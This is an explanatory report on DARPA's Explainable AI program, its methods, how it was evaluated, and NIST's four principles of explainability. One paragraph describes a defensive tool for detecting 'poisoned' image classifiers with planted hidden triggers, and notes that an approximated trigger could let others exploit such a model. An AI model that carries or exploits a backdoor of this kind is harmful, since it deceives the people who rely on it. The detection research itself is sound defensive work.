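# How DARPA's Explainable AI Program Influenced Research and Policy

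## What the program was and how "XAI" became the name of a field

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) refers both to AI that can give people reasons for its outputs and to the research field that studies it. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US Department of Defense, ran a program under that name from 2017 to 2021. The agency paid eleven teams to build AI systems that could explain themselves to their users, and a twelfth to study the psychology of explanation. The field now goes by the program's name, but researchers were working on the problem well before DARPA, and European lawmakers took up a version of it at about the same time as the agency.

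### The black box problem

A black box is a model whose inner workings people cannot follow, even if they can see its inputs and outputs. David Gunning, who managed the program in its first years, illustrated the problem with a photograph of a cat in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2017). A neural network labels the photograph "cat" with a probability of 0.93. The label is right, but the network computed it using many layers of numbers learned in training, and nobody can tell from those numbers why the answer was not "dog", or which photographs the network will get wrong. Gunning wanted the label to come with reasons, such as that the animal has fur, whiskers and claws, and that a particular part of the picture shows a distinguishing feature.

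Older AI systems were easier to explain. They applied logic to symbols that people could more or less read, so engineers could turn a printed trace of a system's steps into an explanation. DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), the call for proposals that opened the program, contains a short history along these lines. The older systems cost too much to build and coped badly with the real world. Machine learning did better, but the internal representations it produced were much harder to read.

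### Dates, teams and money

The plan for the program dates from 2015, according to *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021). DARPA posted the call for proposals on August 10, 2016, briefed interested researchers the next day and accepted submissions until November 1. Work began in May 2017 and ended in 2021. For the first 18 months, each team worked on test problems it had proposed. DARPA planned to spend the remaining 30 months comparing the teams on common problems.

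The twelfth team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, was assigned to summarize what psychologists knew about explanation and turn it into a computational model that could predict whether an explanation would work. The Naval Research Laboratory was the government's evaluator. Gunning and Aha argue in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* that nobody can measure an explanation's worth automatically, because it depends on how much the explanation helps a person. Each developer team therefore had to run experiments with human users.

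The eleven developer teams, as Gunning described them in November 2017, took quite different approaches:

| Lead organization | Problem area | Approach to the model | What the user would get |
|---|---|---|---|
| UC Berkeley | Both | Extra networks that explain a deep network, or networks built from readable modules | Explanations straight from the model, and others fitted to the user's beliefs |
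| Charles River Analytics | Both | Experiments on a trained model, to learn a causal model of it | Narratives |
| UCLA | Both | Deep networks combined with grammars and logic | Explanations by concept, cause and utility |
| Oregon State | Autonomy | Deep learning combined with adaptive programs | Pictures and text for test pilots |
| PARC | Autonomy | A cognitive model layered on a deep network | Interactive displays of states and actions |
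| Carnegie Mellon | Autonomy | New algorithms for learning by trial and reward | Interactive explanations |
| SRI International | Data analytics | Deep networks with attention mechanisms | The evidence for an answer, with a written justification |
| Raytheon BBN | Data analytics | Labels for what single neurons respond to | Arguments in words, pictures and cases |
| UT Dallas | Data analytics | Probabilistic logic instead of deep learning | A model to explore and correct |
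| Texas A&M | Data analytics | A simple model that mimics a deep one | Heat maps and topic clusters |
| Rutgers | Data analytics | An approximate model of a black box | Well-chosen training examples |

At the August briefing, Gunning (2016), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, told bidders to expect eight to twelve developer teams, at roughly $800,000 to $2 million a year each. Eleven teams at those rates would cost $8.8 million to $22 million a year, which fits the budget documents fairly well. DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2018) lists $11.1 million for the program in fiscal year 2017. The 2019 edition lists $17.4 million for 2018, $18.8 million for 2019 and a request of $26.05 million for 2020.

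Those four figures add up to about $73.4 million. This is not the program's total cost, because it leaves out fiscal 2021 and the 2020 figure is only what DARPA requested. For 2019, the agency requested $22 million and received less. The program was a small part of DARPA's work on AI. The trade publication Inside Defense reported that the agency requested $409 million for AI-related research and development in fiscal 2020. The XAI request was about 6 percent of that amount.

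### Explainable to whom

DARPA defined explainable AI by what a person can learn from the system. Gunning and Aha write that explainable AI systems can "explain their rationale to a human user", describe their own strengths and weaknesses, and give the user a sense of how they will behave in the future. A system that gives the reason for one label but doesn't help the user predict when it will fail meets only part of this definition.

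DARPA built the program's two problem areas around users who rely on an AI system to do a job. In data analytics, an intelligence analyst receives recommendations from software that sifts large amounts of video and other data. Many of these recommendations are false alarms, and the analyst has to decide which to pursue and which to report. In autonomy, an operator sends out a self-steering vehicle such as a drone, reviews what it did and why, and decides which missions to give it next.

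Neither of them is someone a computer has made a decision about, such as a rejected loan applicant. But only eight days after DARPA posted the call, McGill University's *A new research trend?* (2016) introduced it with the examples of a bank loan and a job application, and mentioned missiles and drones only afterwards. By the end of the program, DARPA itself also described a wider range of users. *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a set of slides by Turek, who managed the program in its last years, listed developers, policymakers and regulators alongside service members.

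Gunning and Aha also say why DARPA called the program "explainable" and not "interpretable", "comprehensible" or "transparent". The agency wanted people to understand AI systems through good explanations, and it wanted to draw on what social scientists knew about how people explain things to each other. Though Gunning and Aha do not spell this out, "explainable" can also describe a model that nobody can read, as long as something else supplies the reasons, whereas "interpretable" usually describes a model that a person can read.

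### Three strategies

DARPA assumed that the most accurate methods tend to be the hardest to explain, though some researchers later disputed this. It wanted a range of methods that balanced accuracy and explainability differently. Its call for proposals sketched three strategies, and bidders could follow one, combine them or propose something else.

Deep explanation means changing a deep neural network, or adding to it, so that it produces explanations along with its answers. One idea was to adapt image captioning, with one network recognizing what is in a picture and a second learning to write a sentence justifying the answer. In an example from Gunning's 2017 slides, the system labels a bird a downy woodpecker and gives its black and white plumage and the red spot on its crown as reasons. DARPA had already noted in its call that the second network could do this without identifying the features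 the first one used. The stated reasons could therefore be true of the bird without being the reasons for the label.

The second strategy was to use interpretable models, which are simple or structured enough for a person to read directly. DARPA's example was the Bayesian rule list, a short series of if-then rules that an algorithm learns from data. Its inventors had used it to predict strokes. A doctor can read the list from top to bottom and see which rule applied to a patient, so there is no separate explanation that could misdescribe the model.

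Model induction experiments on a black box from outside, without changing it, to build a simpler model that behaves approximately the same way. The call's example is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), by Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin. For the cat photograph, LIME makes many copies with different patches blanked out and runs them through the network. It then fits a weighted sum to the results, counting copies that closely resemble the original for more. Each patch's weight reflects how much its presence raises the probability of "cat", and the patches with the largest weights are the explanation.

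This is a post-hoc explanation, one produced after the fact for a model that people can't interpret directly. LIME works on almost any model because it needs only inputs and outputs. However, the weighted sum is an approximation that holds only for images close to that one photograph.

### Where the name came from

The term "XAI" predates DARPA's program. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schwalbe and Finzel, 2021), a survey of more than 50 surveys, traces the abbreviation to a 2004 paper by van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso. DARPA's call cites that paper among earlier attempts to make symbolic systems explainable. It also lists a 2006 paper co-authored by van Lent, "Building explainable artificial intelligence systems". So the agency adopted an existing term and moved it from the older rule-following systems to machine learning.

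Nextgov's *DARPA Wants Artificial Intelligence To Explain Itself* (2016) appeared in the same month as the call. McGill's notice had "XAI" in its headline, followed by the full phrase in brackets, presumably because readers would not have known the abbreviation. The headline also included a question about whether this was a new research trend, which suggests that someone at a university with no evident stake in the program associated the name with DARPA from the start.

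A November 2017 program update by Gunning included a slide titled "XAI In the News", which listed 14 articles published since April. DARPA chose the articles, so they are not a representative sample of press coverage. Five of the headlines name DARPA, and only one contains the abbreviation "XAI". An article from May 2017 is about the software company Oracle doing research on "Explainable AI", so a company outside the program was already using the phrase in the month the funded work began. Several others are about the black box in general, with titles like "The Dark Secret at the Heart of AI". Reporters were interested in the problem, and DARPA was one of the places they went for stories about it.

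DARPA was soon credited with spreading the term. Schwalbe and Finzel report that Adadi and Berrada, in a widely used 2018 survey, said "XAI" gained popularity among researchers after DARPA published its paper on the subject. Schwalbe and Finzel cite Gunning and Aha's article as that paper, but it came out in 2019, so a 2018 survey cannot have credited it. Most likely Adadi and Berrada meant an earlier DARPA document, such as the call or Gunning's slides, and the reference was later swapped. The claim may well be right anyway, but the two surveys are not independent evidence for it, since one is repeating the other's judgment. The claim also concerns the popularity of the term, not the amount of research.

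Schwalbe and Finzel's survey is better evidence of DARPA's influence on the field's vocabulary. It defines "deep explanation" and "model induction" as basic terms, and presents the program's two aims, explainable models and users who understand them, as the aims of XAI in general. It names LIME, LRP (2015) and Grad-CAM (2017) as prominent ways of achieving the first aim, though LIME and LRP are older than the program. Once DARPA's framework had become the standard way to describe the field, work done independently of the program could look like part of it.

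### Other reasons the field grew

The field became large. Schwalbe and Finzel write of an "exponential boost in research interest," citing four earlier surveys. A team at MIT Lincoln Laboratory went through more than 18,000 papers to find out how often researchers test explanations on people. Neither is a yearly count, so they cannot show whether growth picked up after August 2016 or was already under way.

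Deep learning is the most obvious rival cause, and DARPA's own call describes the problem of explainability as "to some extent, the result of AI's success". As more people used opaque models, more people, including DARPA's managers, wanted to know what the models were doing. The program was partly a response to this demand, which would have existed without it.

Much of the technical groundwork was also in place. LIME went online in February 2016, six months before the call and more than a year before the first team started work, so it cannot be a result of the program. Neither can the Bayesian rule lists of 2015 or a 2014 technique for visualizing what the layers of an image-recognition network respond to. DARPA cites all of these as promising recent research, and Gunning and Aha say the agency based its three strategies on such work. DARPA's contribution at this stage was money and a way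 of sorting methods that others had invented.

It is harder to tell how much the program influenced academic workshops. In 2019, Gunning and Aha cited the many XAI-related workshops at the main conferences on machine learning, AI and human-computer interaction as a sign of growing interest, but they did not credit the program for them. Some organizers may have taken the name from DARPA, but that would not mean that they or the attendees took up the subject because of DARPA.

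European law was another possible influence. Schwalbe and Finzel write that transparency took on a new meaning when the General Data Protection Regulation took effect in May 2018, and that researchers and companies began to put more weight on accountability and a "right of explanation". Their short history discusses the law directly before DARPA but does not say which mattered more. The regulation took effect one year into DARPA's four-year program, so any rise in publications from 2018 onward could have come from either, from deep learning, or from all three.

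The order of events shows that DARPA invented neither the abbreviation nor LIME, and that the agency was using the name before most of the press coverage and the surveys. Learning more would require comparing how many papers use each label. If DARPA mainly supplied a name, papers that call their subject "XAI" should have multiplied faster after 2016 than papers on the same methods that call it something else. If the program also drew people into the work, the total number of these papers should have grown faster than deep learning did. The count would need to include "interpretable machine learning", which Schwalbe and Finzel treat as a research area in its own right, and "trustworthy" and "transparent" AI, which MIT Lincoln Laboratory gives as other names for explainable AI.

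## What researchers took from the program and what they disputed

Methods are easier to trace than a name because researchers date their papers and usually acknowledge their funders. Two well-known methods, Grad-CAM and Network Dissection, were part of the Raytheon BBN team's system for answering questions about images and video. The team included researchers from Georgia Tech and MIT, where most of the inventors of the two methods worked.

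### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM produces a saliency map, a picture that marks the parts of an image that most affected a model's output. It works on convolutional networks, which are commonly used to recognize images. Such a network turns a photograph into a stack of small grids of numbers. A high number in a cell means a certain learned pattern is present in that part of the photograph. Grad-CAM uses the network's last set of grids, which respond to things like ears and wheels but still preserve their locations.

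Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, start from the network's score for one label, such as "tiger cat". They calculate how much the score would change if the number in each cell rose slightly, then average the results over each grid. This gives grid $k$ a weight, $w_k$:

$$w_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{p=1}^{n} \frac{\partial s}{\partial a_{k,p}}$$

Here $s$ is the score for the label, $a_{k,p}$ is the number in cell $p$ of grid $k$, and $n$ is the number of cells in the grid. They then multiply each grid by its weight, add the grids together and set any negative totals to zero:

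$$H_p = \max\left(0,\ \sum_k w_k\, a_{k,p}\right)$$

The result, $H$, is a single coarse grid that the researchers stretch over the photograph as a heat map. In two of the networks they used, the grid is 14 by 14 cells. Cells with negative values tend to belong to other objects in the picture. When the researchers left them in, the error rate in locating objects rose from about 60 to 75 percent.

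In one experiment, the team trained a network on pictures from an image search engine to tell doctors from nurses. The heat maps showed that the network was relying on faces and hairstyles. In the training pictures, 78 percent of the doctors were men and 93 percent of the nurses were women. After the researchers added female doctors and male nurses, accuracy on a more balanced test rose from 82 to 90 percent.

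They also tested the maps on 43 online workers, who saw explanations of photographs containing two kinds of object and were asked which object each explanation was about. The workers were right 61 percent of the time with a sharpened version of Grad-CAM and 44 percent with an older method. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time, so the maps were less clear than they seem when compared only with the older method.

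Grad-CAM went online in October 2016, while DARPA was still accepting proposals. In the 2017 conference version, the researchers thank the National Science Foundation, the Navy, the Army and several companies, but not DARPA's program. In a later, longer version, they also acknowledge a DARPA XAI grant to two of them, Devi Parikh and Dhruv Batra. That version has a new section on putting the explanations into words, using the names that Network Dissection gives to neurons. So the program helped pay for an extension of Grad-CAM but did not create the method.

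### Network Dissection

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) asked whether single neurons in an image network correspond to things people have words for. They assembled a collection of images with labels for 1,197 concepts, from colors and textures to lamps and whole scenes. Most labels mark exactly which pixels show the concept.

They ran all the images through a network and, for each neuron, kept only the strongest 0.5 percent of its responses. They marked the image regions where those responses occurred and compared them with the regions labeled for each concept. The score for a neuron and a concept is the area the two sets of regions share, divided by the total area they cover. A neuron counts as a detector for its best-scoring concept if the score is above 0.04.

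This is a loose standard. If a neuron's regions and the lamps together cover 100,000 pixels, they need to overlap on only a little over 4,000 for the neuron to count as a lamp detector. Bau and colleagues report that changing the threshold changes how many neurons get names, but not which networks have more of them. In the last layer they examined, human raters accepted 71 percent of the automatic names and 91 percent of names that people had written. In the first layer, they accepted 37 percent and 82 percent.

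One experiment tested whether individual neurons were more informative than random combinations of them. The researchers randomly mixed the outputs of one layer, which need not change the network's answers because a later step can undo the mixing exactly. But the number of distinct concepts they could find fell by 80 percent, so in that network, at least, single neurons were much more informative.

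Network Dissection dates from April 2017, a month before the program's teams started work, and doesn't acknowledge the program. An extended version published that November, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), acknowledges a DARPA XAI contract. It applies the method to more kinds of network and uses the named neurons to explain single predictions. Raytheon BBN's system needed such explanations, and Gunning and Aha give the example of explaining that an object is a bicycle because it has two wheels and handlebars.

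David Bau went on to lead a research group at Northeastern University that studies the inner workings of large language models. Researchers in that field still debate whether to look for meaning in single neurons or in combinations of them. Bau's work connects the program to current interpretability research, but he was working on this question before the DARPA funding began.

### What the program's teams built

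There is a stronger case for crediting the program with Guided Zoom, which uses explanations to correct a network's mistakes. In *Guided Zoom*, Bargal, Zunino and colleagues (2018) acknowledge funding from the program and from IARPA, the intelligence agencies' equivalent of DARPA. Most of them worked at Boston University, which was part of the Berkeley team.

When bird species look alike, the right one is often among a network's top few predictions but not first. For each of the top three or five predictions, Guided Zoom makes a saliency map and cuts out the patch of the photograph that best supports that prediction. It does this twice more, each time blacking out the patches already taken. A second network, trained on patches from photographs that the first network had classified correctly, scores how well each patch fits the prediction. The final answer combines these scores with the first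 network's probabilities.

Using the top three guesses, Guided Zoom raised accuracy on 200 bird species from 82.3 to 85.0 percent, or about 160 more correct answers on roughly 6,000 test photographs. Accuracy rose from 86.9 to 88.4 percent on dog breeds and from 87.5 to 89.1 percent on aircraft. With a stronger starting network, the gain on birds was smaller, from 86.5 to 87.6 percent. Turek presented Guided Zoom in July 2021 as evidence that explainable AI can improve performance. The results support this, but no person sees the explanations in this method, so the results don't show whether the explanations help users.

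In another project, a Carnegie Mellon team built a tool to help users find "poisoned" image classifiers, in which an attacker has planted a hidden trigger that causes wrong answers. Turek reports that a person using the tool did better than the automated detectors available in September 2020. The team also found that an approximation of the trigger could cause wrong answers, so people other than the original attacker could exploit a poisoned model.

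DARPA scheduled the teams to deliver software libraries and toolkits at the end of the program. The Explainable AI Toolkit (XAITK) has a public website that also describes the program's history. Kitware, a software company on the Berkeley team, developed an open-source package under the XAITK name for making saliency maps. Some of the software therefore outlived the program, though we can't tell from this how many people use it.

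### Testing explanations on people

The program's psychology team described what an explanation should achieve. Clancey's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Research* names the team's members as Robert Hoffman, Gary Klein, Shane Mueller and Clancey himself. In their account, an explanation improves the user's mental model, which is the user's understanding of how a system works and what it will do next. A better mental model should help the user do the job and lead to appropriate trust, which means relying on the system when it is right and not when it is wrong.

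Each link can fail separately. A user might like an explanation, for example, and still be no better at predicting the system's behavior. The team therefore proposed separate measures. Researchers could check an explanation against criteria for a good one, ask users how satisfied they were, have them predict what the system would do, score their work, and test whether they knew when to rely on the system.

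The evaluation plan had four experimental conditions:

- The explainable system gives no explanations.
- The same system explains everything it does.
- The same system gives only partial explanations.
- Users work with a state-of-the-art system that cannot explain itself.

Comparing the first two conditions shows what the explanations add. The partial explanations help identify which features matter. The last condition guards against a team making its system explainable by making it worse.

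Turek counts 12,700 participants in total. About 10,800 worked unsupervised, for example on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and researchers guided the other 1,900 through the experiments. Users preferred systems that explained their decisions. But explanations improved users' performance only when the task was hard enough for help to be useful, and the effort of interpreting an explanation could make performance worse. Explanations helped more when the AI was wrong, and were particularly valuable in unusual cases. Letting users give the system advice raised their trust much more than explanations alone did.

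The preference for explanations is the weakest of these findings, since people can prefer explanations that don't help them. Higher trust is good only if the system deserves it. A study by Rutgers and GE Healthcare shows why the separate measures were useful. Radiologists saw example images chosen to teach them how an algorithm detects a collapsed lung. They could then predict the algorithm's answers better than they could predict whether the patient had the condition. This is good evidence about their mental model of the algorithm, but not evidence that they became better at diagnosis.

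Oregon State's team reported a series of studies, including the disappointing ones. In *From "No Clear Winner" to an Effective XAI Process*, Dodge, Anderson and colleagues first had 124 people watch an AI play a simple strategy game. One group saw no explanations, one saw saliency maps, one saw bars showing the rewards the AI expected from each action, and one saw both. Participants tried to predict 14 of the AI's decisions and then described how it worked. Only the group that saw both kinds of explanation gave significantly better descriptions than the group that saw none. Predictions were erratic in every group and showed no sign of improving over time.

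The researchers came to suspect that people needed a procedure for using explanations, so they adapted the after-action review, which the US Army devised in the 1970s. A facilitator describes the game and the AI's objective. At each decision under review, the user says what should happen, watches what happens, tries to explain it, and writes down any lesson. At the end, the user draws lessons from all the decisions together.

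In the final study, participants looked for flaws in the reasoning of an AI playing a game based on StarCraft II. They had experience with strategy games but no background in AI. Everyone had the same explanations, but only some followed the review procedure. Those who did reported an average of 13.2 problems, compared with 6.3 for the others. They also found more of the ten flaws on the researchers' list, and a larger share of their reports were correct. Because both groups had the explanations, the difference is evidence for the procedure, not for the explanations. Dodge and colleagues concluded that it is better to treat explaining an AI as a kind of teaching than as handing over a finished product.

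Few researchers outside the program seem to have adopted its practice of testing explanations on people. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found 18,254 papers on explainable or interpretable AI. They searched the titles and abstracts for phrases such as "human feedback" and "user interview", which left 253 papers. They set aside 16 as off topic, read the rest, and found that 128 had tested explanations on people. That is 0.7 percent of the total, while Suh had expected 30 or 40 percent. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where they work, gives the number of papers as 126 rather than 128.

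The true share is probably higher. The search terms did not include "user study", a common name for this kind of experiment, and the search would have missed papers that mentioned their tests only in the main text. Suh and colleagues cite an earlier review of 300 papers from leading conferences, in which one in five tested explanations on users. They argue that even if their own figure is ten times too low, the share is still only 7 percent. Some of the tests they found were also poor. Thirteen papers did not report how many participants they had, and some relied on only two or three experts.

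Neither figure is broken down by year, so they don't show whether testing became more common after DARPA required it. But most of the field still did not test on people years after DARPA made every developer team do so. Members of the psychology team kept arguing for better tests after the program ended. Clancey lists a 2023 article on the "minimum necessary rigor" for evaluating how people and AI work together.

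### The accuracy and explainability chart

The program's best-known and most disputed chart plots types of machine learning by performance and explainability, with deep learning at one end and decision trees at the other. It illustrates DARPA's assumption that better-performing models are less explainable.

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, criticized DARPA's chart in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models* (2019). Rudin had helped invent the Bayesian rule lists that DARPA cited as promising. She objected that the chart was based on no data and that its axes had no units. In her experience, simple models often do about as well as complex ones when the data consist of meaningful facts, such as a person's age or criminal record. She also argued that a post-hoc explanation must be wrong some of the time, because an explanation that always matched the black box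 could replace it.

One of Rudin's examples is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. It can draw on more than 130 pieces of information, and its formula is a trade secret. She compared it with a short list of rules that an algorithm had learned from data on defendants in Florida, and the two were about equally accurate. The list predicts a new arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses, and for anyone with more than three prior offenses. It predicts no arrest for everyone else.

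This is a strong argument against using COMPAS. It is weaker evidence against the chart, since COMPAS is a black box mainly because its owner keeps the formula secret. The comparison does not show that a short list of rules could match deep learning at recognizing photographs.

In DARPA's defense, Gunning and Aha call the chart "notional", meaning that it illustrates an idea rather than reporting measurements. The program also funded interpretable models, Rudin's preferred approach, as one of its three strategies. UT Dallas worked on a family of models that includes decision trees, and Carnegie Mellon tried to develop decision-making systems that were explainable from the start.

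Although the chart is described as notional, Gunning and Aha also make the factual claim that the best-performing methods are often the least explainable. The evaluation plan required teams to compare the accuracy of their models with that of unexplainable ones, so the program should have produced data for a real chart. Turek's 2021 slides add the program's own techniques to the chart, but the chart is still labeled "notional".

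Evidence from image networks is mixed on whether making a model explainable reduces its accuracy. Selvaraju and colleagues compared Grad-CAM with an earlier method that required rebuilding the network. The rebuilt network's classification error rate was about three percentage points higher. Grad-CAM avoided this loss of accuracy because it left the network unchanged, but its maps are the kind of post-hoc explanation that Rudin distrusts.

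Bau and colleagues found no consistent trade-off between accuracy and explainability when they counted neurons with recognizable meanings. Deeper networks tended to have more of these neurons, and networks with more object detectors tended to do better on a separate recognition task. But one common training technique raised accuracy from 50.0 to 50.5 percent and substantially reduced the number of recognizable neurons. The trade-off seems to depend on the data, the method and what counts as explainable, so showing it as a single curve is misleading.

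Interpretable models need testing too. Suh and colleagues found papers whose authors skipped human tests because they considered their models explainable by design. Suh and colleagues cite earlier research in which experts were far too confident that they understood methods they had helped create.

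## US government principles: NIST and the Department of Defense

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement institute, also took up the question of what makes a good explanation. On August 18, 2020, while DARPA's teams were still at work, *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (Draft)* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2020) proposed voluntary principles for judging whether an AI system is explainable. NIST invited public comments, held a workshop in January 2021 and published the final report that September.

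### The four principles

The final report, *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), calls its principles explanation, meaningful, explanation accuracy and knowledge limits. It illustrates knowledge limits with software that identifies bird species from photographs, and the same software can illustrate the other three.

The explanation principle requires a system to supply evidence or reasons, but sets no standard for their quality. A classifier that outputs only "cardinal" doesn't satisfy it, but adding "because it has a red crest" would be enough, even if the reason were false or nobody could understand it.

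The meaningful principle requires that the intended audience understand the explanation. A birdwatcher would understand an explanation that cites a red crest. An engineer fixing the classifier might need far more detail, which would be useless to the birdwatcher. Phillips and colleagues add that the same person may need different explanations as their experience with a system grows.

An explanation is accurate if it gives the system's actual reason for its output. If the classifier had learned to recognize cardinals by the snow in the background, "because it has a red crest" would be an inaccurate explanation, even for a bird that has one. DARPA had noted this risk in its 2016 call for proposals. Phillips and colleagues distinguish explanation accuracy from decision accuracy, which is whether the label is right. A system can explain a correct label inaccurately or a wrong label accurately.

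Under the knowledge limits principle, a system should answer only under the conditions its designers intended, and only when it is confident enough. Given a photograph of an apple, a bird classifier should report that it found no bird. If the photograph shows a bird but is too blurry to identify the species, the classifier should report that instead of guessing.

Commenters disagreed most sharply about this last principle. *MITRE Response to NIST Call for Comments* (Hadjimichael, 2020), from a nonprofit that does research for the US government, pointed out that a classifier trained only to tell bird species apart has no category for "not a bird", so it will label the apple as a bird. It argued that the principle adds nothing if the classifier can instead give every species a low probability, because the user then already knows that the answer is unreliable. The Future of Life Institute (2020),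 a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, called knowledge limits perhaps the most important of the four principles. It argued that a single probability is not enough because it mixes different kinds of uncertainty, such as uncertainty about a photograph that falls between two known species and uncertainty about one unlike anything in the training data.

Hadjimichael's example shows that an ordinary classifier would need an extra component to satisfy the knowledge limits principle. That component could be useful, since a classifier can assign a high probability to the wrong bird. Phillips and colleagues reviewed dozens of ways to test whether explanations are meaningful or accurate, but left out tests of knowledge limits because they knew of little work on them.

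### What changed after the public comments

All four definitions changed between the draft and the final report:

| Principle | August 2020 draft | September 2021 final report |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Evidence or reasons for "all outputs" | Evidence or reasons for "outputs and/or processes" |
| Meaningful | Understandable to "individual users" | Understandable to the "intended consumer(s)" |
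| Explanation accuracy | Reflects the process that generated the output | Reflects the reason for the output, the system's process, or both |
| Knowledge limits | Operates under intended conditions *or* with sufficient confidence | Operates under intended conditions *and* with sufficient confidence |

NIST lists more than 50 people and organizations that commented. Technology companies and their trade groups objected to the demand that systems give reasons for all outputs. Google (2020) gave the example of GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion adjustable numbers. An explanation that faithfully covered all of them would be incomprehensible, and producing one for every output would take too much computing. Google argued that it can be more useful to explain how a system works in general, for example with a "model card" that describes its design, appropriate uses and limitations.

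The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade group, also questioned whether every system needs to be explainable. ITI (2020) contrasted a mortgage decision with an app that turns a profile picture into a Renaissance portrait, and said the app's users probably don't need to know how it works. In the final report, Phillips and colleagues acknowledge that some AI systems may not need explanations and apply the principles only to systems that are meant or required to be explainable.

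The new wording on "processes" is a large concession, because Phillips and colleagues define a system's process to include its design, its documentation and information about its data. A company could therefore satisfy the explanation principle by publishing a general description of its bird classifier, without explaining why the classifier labeled a particular bird a cardinal. This makes the principle practical for more systems, but less useful to someone who wants to know why a system made a particular decision.

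Several commenters found "individual users" unclear. The Center for Data Innovation (2020), a think tank, asked whether an explanation had to suit, for example, each doctor or doctors as a group. ITI complained that the draft used "humans", "users" and "consumers" interchangeably. Hadjimichael suggested "intended users", which is very close to the final wording, although the abstract of the final report still refers to "individual users".

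The change from "or" to "and" makes the knowledge limits principle stricter. Suppose the bird classifier is 95 percent confident that the apple is a cardinal. Read literally, the draft allowed it to answer because it was confident enough, but the final wording requires it to decline because it was not designed for apples.

Phillips and colleagues also broadened the definition of "output". The draft defined it as the result of a query, which fits a bird classifier but not a self-driving car. Haga and Vickers (2020), of the Institute for Defense Analyses, pointed this out, and the Future of Life Institute proposed adding the actions an AI system takes. The final definition covers actions and gives automated driving as an example. The principles now apply more clearly to self-steering vehicles like those in DARPA's autonomy problem area, but the comments are enough to explain the change without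 DARPA's influence.

Phillips and colleagues thank the commenters as a group without saying which comment led to which change. The match with Hadjimichael's wording suggests that his comments had some influence, but they did not adopt all of his corrections. Some researchers argue that explanations do not need to describe a system's inner workings accurately, and Hadjimichael noticed that the sentence about them was missing the word "not". The final report still leaves it out, so the sentence gives the opposite of those researchers' view.

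### How close the principles are to DARPA's

NIST's principles overlap with DARPA's definition of explainable AI. The explanation principle corresponds to DARPA's requirement that a system explain its rationale, and the knowledge limits principle roughly corresponds to the requirement that it describe its weaknesses. But DARPA wanted users to know when to rely on a system, whereas NIST wanted the system to decline to answer. Hadjimichael observed that this is more a requirement that a system govern its own use than a property of an explanation.

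None of the four principles includes DARPA's goal that users should be able to anticipate what a system will do. Prediction appears only in NIST's review of ways to test whether an explanation is meaningful. In one such test, people predict the system's output for a new input. Another measures how quickly and accurately they do a job with the system's help. The program's psychology team had proposed similar measures, but Phillips and colleagues illustrate the tests mostly with other researchers' experiments, so DARPA was not the only possible source.

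None of the psychology team's measures directly tests NIST's principle of explanation accuracy. A false explanation might lead users to make bad predictions that expose it, but it could also satisfy users and happen to help them. NIST treats whether an explanation is true as a separate question, which researchers can partly answer without human subjects. In one such test, they delete the pixels that a saliency map marks as important and check whether the model's score for the label falls.

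DARPA and NIST also treated trust differently. DARPA aimed for appropriate trust, which sometimes means less trust. Haga and Vickers similarly argued to NIST that trust is undesirable when a system is unreliable and that explanations should help users match their trust to the system's performance. In the final report, Phillips and colleagues still present increased trust as a benefit, although they also expect the knowledge limits principle to prevent misleading or dangerous answers.

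The two agencies also used psychology differently. DARPA wanted to learn from how people explain things to each other. Phillips and colleagues used psychology to ask whether people can meet the four principles when explaining their own decisions, and concluded that people often can't. In experiments on "choice blindness", for example, people gave reasons for choices they had never made. NIST kept this comparison with people in the report, although Hadjimichael and the Institute for Defense Analyses questioned whether it belonged there and the Future of Life Institute worried that readers would take human performance as good enough for AI.

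### Evidence of a link to DARPA

DARPA does not appear in the final report's text or in its 153 references. It is also absent from NIST's announcement of the draft and from the draft's opening pages, which ComplexDiscovery's *NIST Proposes Four Principles for Explainable AI Systems* (2020) reprinted.

NIST knew about the program. Hadjimichael listed DARPA among the organizations working on explainability and cited Gunning and Aha's article about the program. Phillips and colleagues did not add the article to their references, though they did add other work that commenters suggested. Leslie, of the Alan Turing Institute in London, complained that the draft ignored guidance on explaining AI decisions that he had co-written for the British government's data protection regulator. The final report cites this guidance several times, including in its definition of "process".

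Phillips and colleagues do cite Robert Hoffman, Shane Mueller and other members of the program's psychology team on criteria for good explanations, a scale for measuring users' satisfaction, and differences in what people find satisfying. These citations show that the program influenced NIST, but mostly in its discussion of how to evaluate explanations. One of the cited papers, on principles for explaining AI to users, dates from 2021, so it cannot have shaped the original four principles.

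They also cite what appears to be Oregon State's strategy game experiment and report that people were most accurate when they had both saliency maps and reward bars. This is more favorable than Dodge and colleagues' own account, in which having both improved people's descriptions of the AI but not their predictions.

Hoffman, a leading member of DARPA's psychology team, evidently did not regard NIST's principles as an application of the team's work. On the day NIST released the draft, he told the agency in an email that its literature review was conceptually out of date and that each of the four principles "is a myth" (Hoffman, 2020, *NIST Draft on Explainability*). He didn't explain his objection to the principles in the email, which is only a few lines long.

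Phillips and colleagues give different reasons for the growing demand for explanations: the desire for trustworthy AI, and laws that require information about the reasoning behind decisions. They cite the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a US law on consumers' credit information, and Article 13 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation. The Center for Data Innovation objected that the US law does not require credit reporting agencies to share the rationale for their decisions, but NIST kept the reference. NIST was concerned with people such as loan applicants, patients and defendants, who were not the users DARPA designed its program for.

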